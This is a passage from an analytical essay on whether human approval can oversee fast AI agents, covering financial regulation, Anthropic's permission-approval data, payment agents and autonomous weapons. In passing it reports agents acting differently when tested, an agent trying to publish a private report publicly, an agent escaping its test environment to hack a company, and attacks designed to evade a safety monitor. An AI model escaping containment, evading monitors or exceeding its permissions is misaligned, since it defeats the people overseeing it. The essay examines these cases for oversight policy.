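It is easiest to blame an officer who makes one choice at the end, although she may have approved something she could not understand. Chiodo and colleagues favour long exchanges between a person and the system, which reveal more of the reasoning but make it harder to tell who caused a mistake. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable.

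That seems too strong, because the trade-off arises when a court has to trace harm back to a single act. If a statute makes the employer liable whichever step went wrong, a long exchange between officer and software does not weaken the injured person's claim. The long exchange is still a problem for the employer, which has to find out what to fix.

For cases that no statute settles, Chiodo and colleagues look to British asbestos litigation. Workers who had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, often could not prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fibre that caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. A court could similarly divide liability for a faulty decision among the supplier of the model, the organisation that used it and perhaps the reviewer.

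Dividing liability leaves victims undercompensated when one of the liable parties cannot pay. If a court held a supplier liable for 60% of a £100,000 loss and the supplier had gone bankrupt, the injured person could recover only £40,000. Within months, Parliament reversed the ruling that had divided liability in mesothelioma cases and let victims claim the whole sum from any responsible employer.

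### Firms and senior managers

Most rules on automated decisions put the duty on organisations. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must be able to show that it complies. The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. EU trading rules hold a firm responsible for algorithms it bought. These rules don't prevent an employer from disciplining the person who reviewed a decision, or an injured person from suing that reviewer for negligence.

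The EDPS also wants organisations to change how they investigate failures. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should first ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage, and then why the controller did not react. Citigroup's missed alerts in 2022, for which regulators fined the bank, would be a fair test of this approach.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, a named senior manager answers for each important area of a financial firm. Regulators can penalise that person if the firm breaks the rules in their area and they did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In the invented case, responsibility would move from the reviewer who had 30 seconds per file to the person who approved a target of 840 files a day. This is the reverse of a crumple zone, because the manager could have changed the target, hired more staff or withdrawn the software.

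The regime was not designed for software that acts by itself, and the FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine, among other things, whether it would cope. His report, Mills (2026), in *AI and the future of retail financial services*, describes five roles for people as AI takes on more of the work:

- As operators, they use AI as a tool.
- As collaborators, they plan and act together with it.
- In the consultant arrangement, AI compares options and makes a recommendation, and the person decides.
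- As approvers, they authorise actions that AI has prepared.
- As observers, they monitor results while AI acts continuously within agreed limits.

The danger of a token signature is greatest for approvers, who are "in the loop". When people are observers, or "on the loop", often no human decides the individual case, so responsibility has to rest with whoever set the limits.

Mills concludes that the Senior Managers Regime still applies, and reports that no firm argued for changing its model of accountability. Firms have reason to prefer rules they already know, so their agreement is only modest evidence that the regime will work. Mills adds that accountability becomes harder to trace as systems become more autonomous, especially when models change over time and firms depend on outside suppliers and other parties' AI agents. He expects that regulators and firms will have to work out how the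 regime operates in these cases.

A senior manager could also become a crumple zone. Suppose a supplier updates a model overnight without her knowledge, and it begins refusing good customers. She could not have inspected the model, so whether she took reasonable steps would depend on what she had arranged beforehand, such as a contract requiring notice of changes, tests after each update, and a way to switch the model off. Her liability would follow her control quite closely if regulators judged her on those arrangements, but if they judged her on the outcome, she would be in much the same position as the driver.

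The regime also covers only regulated finance. In consumer research for the review, about 26% of people said they trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that the formal routes for redress would not apply. A customer who loses money on a bank's automated advice can complain to the bank, and a named manager may have to explain it, but someone who follows advice from one of the general-purpose tools makes the final decision herself and in most cases bears the loss.

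## What control remains when a system acts faster or more often than people can check?

A reviewer who needs two minutes per case can check 240 cases in an eight-hour day. If a system takes 10,000 actions a day, the organisation needs about 42 reviewers to check them all, or a rule for skipping most of them. Forty-two reviewers can keep up only if the actions are spread evenly through the day. If half arrive in one hour, checking them within that hour would take about 167 people.

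An organisation can hire more reviewers when there are too many decisions to check, but no number of reviewers could approve prices that a trading firm revises many times a second.

### Financial regulators and the human in the loop

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on 30 June, Sarah Breeden said that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic (Breeden, 2026). She argued that regulators had not designed the present rules with autonomous agents in mind. CNA described this as a potential shift, because the Bank of England had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

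Like the FMSB, Breeden worried that many agents could react to the same event in the same way. In her view, regulators therefore need to consider whether anyone can observe and contain what the models do together, as well as whether firms use their models well.

An industry group that advises the Bank and the FCA made the same point the same month, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Its members distinguished problems that spread within minutes, such as those after an outage at a shared supplier, from mistakes that build up slowly across firms. If twelve lenders used one supplier's model and it underrated the risk of one type of loan, each lender would see a few extra defaults, and only someone able to compare all twelve would notice a pattern.

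Firms already have kill switches, and an exchange's automatic pause seems to have helped in the 2010 flash crash. The Bank of England is still studying Breeden's idea of a market-wide halt. It also runs Project Logos with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, using AI agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden hopes such simulations will show which features of an agent's design lead to herding, and whether designers could build public policy aims into an agent's objective. She also noted that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, which limits how much a simulation can prove.

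According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), by November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was also worried that agents could move savers' deposits and investments so quickly that banks and regulators would have less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. The committee thought that agents still played only a limited role in the most important financial functions, and it wanted safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority.

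In a speech the same month, Jonathan Hall compared AI agents with the human delegates that firms have always used. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that he warned agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. Still, his comparison makes the loss of case-by-case approval look less alarming, since a firm controls its human traders mainly by giving them a mandate, checking their results and dismissing them if necessary.

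In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published draft guidance that advised firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees". The final version, published on 15 October, dropped the phrase and warned that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. An agent's abilities can also change when it gets new tools or instructions, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. A manager who tells a trader to reduce the firm's exposure can assume that the trader knows what she would never want done. She has less reason to assume this of an agent, and the agent's record is a weaker guide to how it will behave once somebody has connected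 it to a new system.

The final guidance therefore asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. A trigger might be any payment of more than £5,000 to a new recipient. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on how important and risky the use is, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is. When it published the draft, the FSB (2026) said that its 12 recommended practices are not meant to set an international standard.

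Some financial firms would go further in replacing human approval with other controls. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails, and that AI agents had led some to question the whole idea of a human in the loop. Members of the industry group suggested simulating crises to explore how a system might fail. Firms would save money by employing fewer reviewers, so their view needs some independent support.

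### What users approve when an agent keeps asking

Some of the best evidence on approval comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results because it sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Unless users change the settings, such an agent can ask permission before each risky step. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks dangerous ones the default on several of its plans.

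Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, since most commands are harmless, and a rejected plan may only reflect a different taste in software. The two figures don't measure the same thing, but they suggest that people give more thought to a few large questions than to many small ones.

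To find out whether users would notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They then ran the same commands past the automatic check:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
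| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89%. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the check alone. Testers also grew less careful with repetition, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also benefits if its agent can work longer without interruptions. But the gap is very large, and the fall over a session is what one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about monitoring.

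Many users had already stopped approving actions one by one. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Data from real sessions also support the automatic check, but more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, against 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Another AI model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between users or tasks may explain part of the gap.

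Approval habits also change with experience. An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

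Experienced users seem to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the system and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop"). That could be a sensible use of attention. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more relaxed about it from the start. Users may also interrupt because they have a better idea, so the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they caught.

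### Agents that spend their owner's money

So far, consumers have mostly used agents for recommendations and made the purchases themselves. Breeden reports that technology companies, payment systems and merchants are working to automate the purchase too, so that someone could ask an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge. The person would then approve a goal and perhaps a budget, but not each payment.

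Suppose a man lets an agent spend £80 a week on groceries. It spends £75 at a shop he has never heard of, and the food never arrives. He authorised the spending but did not choose the shop. The bank would have to find out which system made the payment, whom it acted for and how much authority it had, and someone would have to bear the loss. The Financial Policy Committee considers liability and compensation in such cases unresolved, and some institutions have restricted other companies' agents from using customer accounts.

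In October 2026, the FCA said it would work with industry, other regulators and the leading AI companies on a framework for agents that act on a customer's behalf, covering their identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Legal 500 reports that the FCA also confirmed that firms' duty to report major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses would be especially useful here, because customers have no reason to complain when a limit stops an agent from emptying an account.

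Authorities could also use payment systems to control AI agents. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that they could register the wallets that agents control, cap the value or number of payments, flag unusual ones and prepare powers to cut off an agent's access in high-risk situations. Authorities could then at least stop an agent from paying for things, even if nobody could switch it off.

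### People and weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons is less strict than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not prohibit such weapons or require a person to approve each target. It requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve most of them before development and again before use.

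What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive exempts some defensive systems from the senior review, such as those that protect crewed ships from sudden missile attacks. A sailor might have only a few seconds to respond to several missiles at once, so the commander decides in advance when and where to switch the system on and what kinds of targets it may engage.

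Armies can also use software only to propose targets, which leaves the formal decision with an officer. In *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system that marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to one source, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Before the army approved wide use of the list, it had checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that about 10% were wrong. The Israeli army disputes the account. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts must examine every target independently.

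If the officers' account is right, the army could estimate from the sample how many of the names were wrong, about 3,700 if the rate held for the whole list, but not which ones. Spending twenty seconds checking whether a target was a man would have corrected few of those errors. The system produced names faster than people could check them, but the army decided how long a name could wait, so a proper review was still possible. A hundred officers could have split the 37,000 names, spent half an hour on each, and finished in about 23 eight-hour days.

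Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* in The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

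### What the substitutes for approval miss

Software that pays suppliers is a simpler case for comparing the controls that can replace approval. Suppose a company's agent pays 10,000 invoices a day, averaging £200 each, for a total of £2 million a day.

A limit on size is the easiest control to apply. If no payment can exceed £1,000, no single mistake can cost more than that. But if a fault made the agent pay every invoice twice, each duplicate would still be within the limit. A daily limit of £2.2 million on total payments would stop the agent, but only after it had paid £1.1 million in duplicates. Limits on scope, such as a list of approved suppliers, also cap the damage without identifying errors, so a wrong payment of normal size to an approved supplier still goes through. All these limits apply to one company at a time, so they would miss a mistake that many companies' agents make together.

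The company could instead make the actions reversible, for instance by holding every payment for a day before it becomes final. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. An unpaid supplier will soon complain, but one that was paid twice may keep quiet. Some actions cannot be undone. In one of Anthropic's examples, its agent failed to upload an internal report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automatic check stopped it. If the report had been published, deleting it would not have removed any copies other people had made.

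Random sampling detects faults that repeat. One reviewer can check 240 of the day's payments, or 2.4%. If a fault affects 50 invoices a day, the chance of sampling at least one of them is about 70% on the first day and about 91% by the end of the second. A single fraudulent payment has a 2.4% chance of being sampled, and the reviewer would probably see it only after the money had gone.

Automatic monitors check everything and are not affected by fatigue. The block rate of Anthropic's check stayed flat regardless of session length. But a check that stops 89% of dangerous commands lets through about one in nine. If an agent made ten such attempts and the check's misses were independent, there would be a 69% chance that at least one succeeded. Attackers can also find a monitor's weak points. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed attacks against Anthropic's check, and Anthropic's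 later improvements cut the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%.

A test can easily overstate a monitor's effect if the system it guards already resists most attacks. Another contractor hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with the check switched on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without the check, so the models resisted nearly all of them unaided. The check also hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user, who has got used to not being asked, may then have to decide the most difficult cases of the day.

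A halt works only if a person or a program detects a reason to use it. It suits sudden failures with obvious symptoms, such as a price collapse, but errors that build up slowly across several firms might never trigger one. The operator must also still be able to reach the system. In July 2026, as CNA notes, an OpenAI agent escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. An operator who controls only the test environment may not be able to stop an agent that has left it. This is one argument for also giving other parties controls, such as the power to cut off payments.

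A company can combine these controls, because limits catch large payments and sampling catches frequent faults. The hardest action to catch is rare, normal in size, and impossible to undo, and the monitor classifies it as legitimate. A wrong name on a list of targets closely fits this description.

### Must some decisions stay with a person at any speed?

Some people hold that certain decisions should require a human choice, however long it takes. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a weapon chooses its own targets and commits what would be a war crime, nobody can fairly be held responsible, because neither the programmer nor the commander chose the act and a machine cannot meaningfully be punished. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. Those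 who would require a human choice think a low error rate is not enough, because a person whose life is at stake is owed a human judgement about their particular case.

Others hold that limits and accountability are enough, and their strongest example is the ship under missile attack. If the crew had to approve each interception, the ship could be lost. The commander chose to switch on the defences and can answer for that choice. Many financial firms take a similar view of trading. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval of every action in its February study.

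The two sides partly disagree about whether a choice made in advance counts as a human choice about each case. The answer seems to depend on how well the person could foresee the cases. Almost anything that flies fast at a warship on the open sea during an attack is a missile, so the commander has a good idea of what the system will hit. An officer who approves a whole list of people because 90% of the names are right doesn't know whether any particular person on it was correctly identified.

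Human approval also depends on whether a case can safely wait. A ship's crew cannot wait, but a purchase can usually wait until its owner has time to look at it. Some American laws similarly let software approve medical care but reserve denials for a clinician, so only the more harmful answer has to wait for a person. Where waiting is safe, people who argue that a system is too fast for human approval are objecting to its cost.

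The experiments on approval weaken the first side's case but don't defeat it. A rule that demands a signature for each of 10,000 actions a day would produce mostly the kind of approval that Anthropic's testers gave. If the company instead reserved one action in a hundred for a person, one reviewer would have 100 cases a day and almost five minutes for each. For people to make real choices, the system must either take far fewer actions or require human decisions on far fewer of them.

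Accountability can deter carelessness and compensate people for lost money, but it cannot repair a death. The rules on who is liable when agents make payments do not yet exist, so it is too early to rely on them in place of approval. The FSB's triggers are a compromise in which people approve only the riskiest actions. But the FSB lets each firm set its own triggers, and because the firm also pays the reviewers, it has a reason to choose triggers that send few actions to review.
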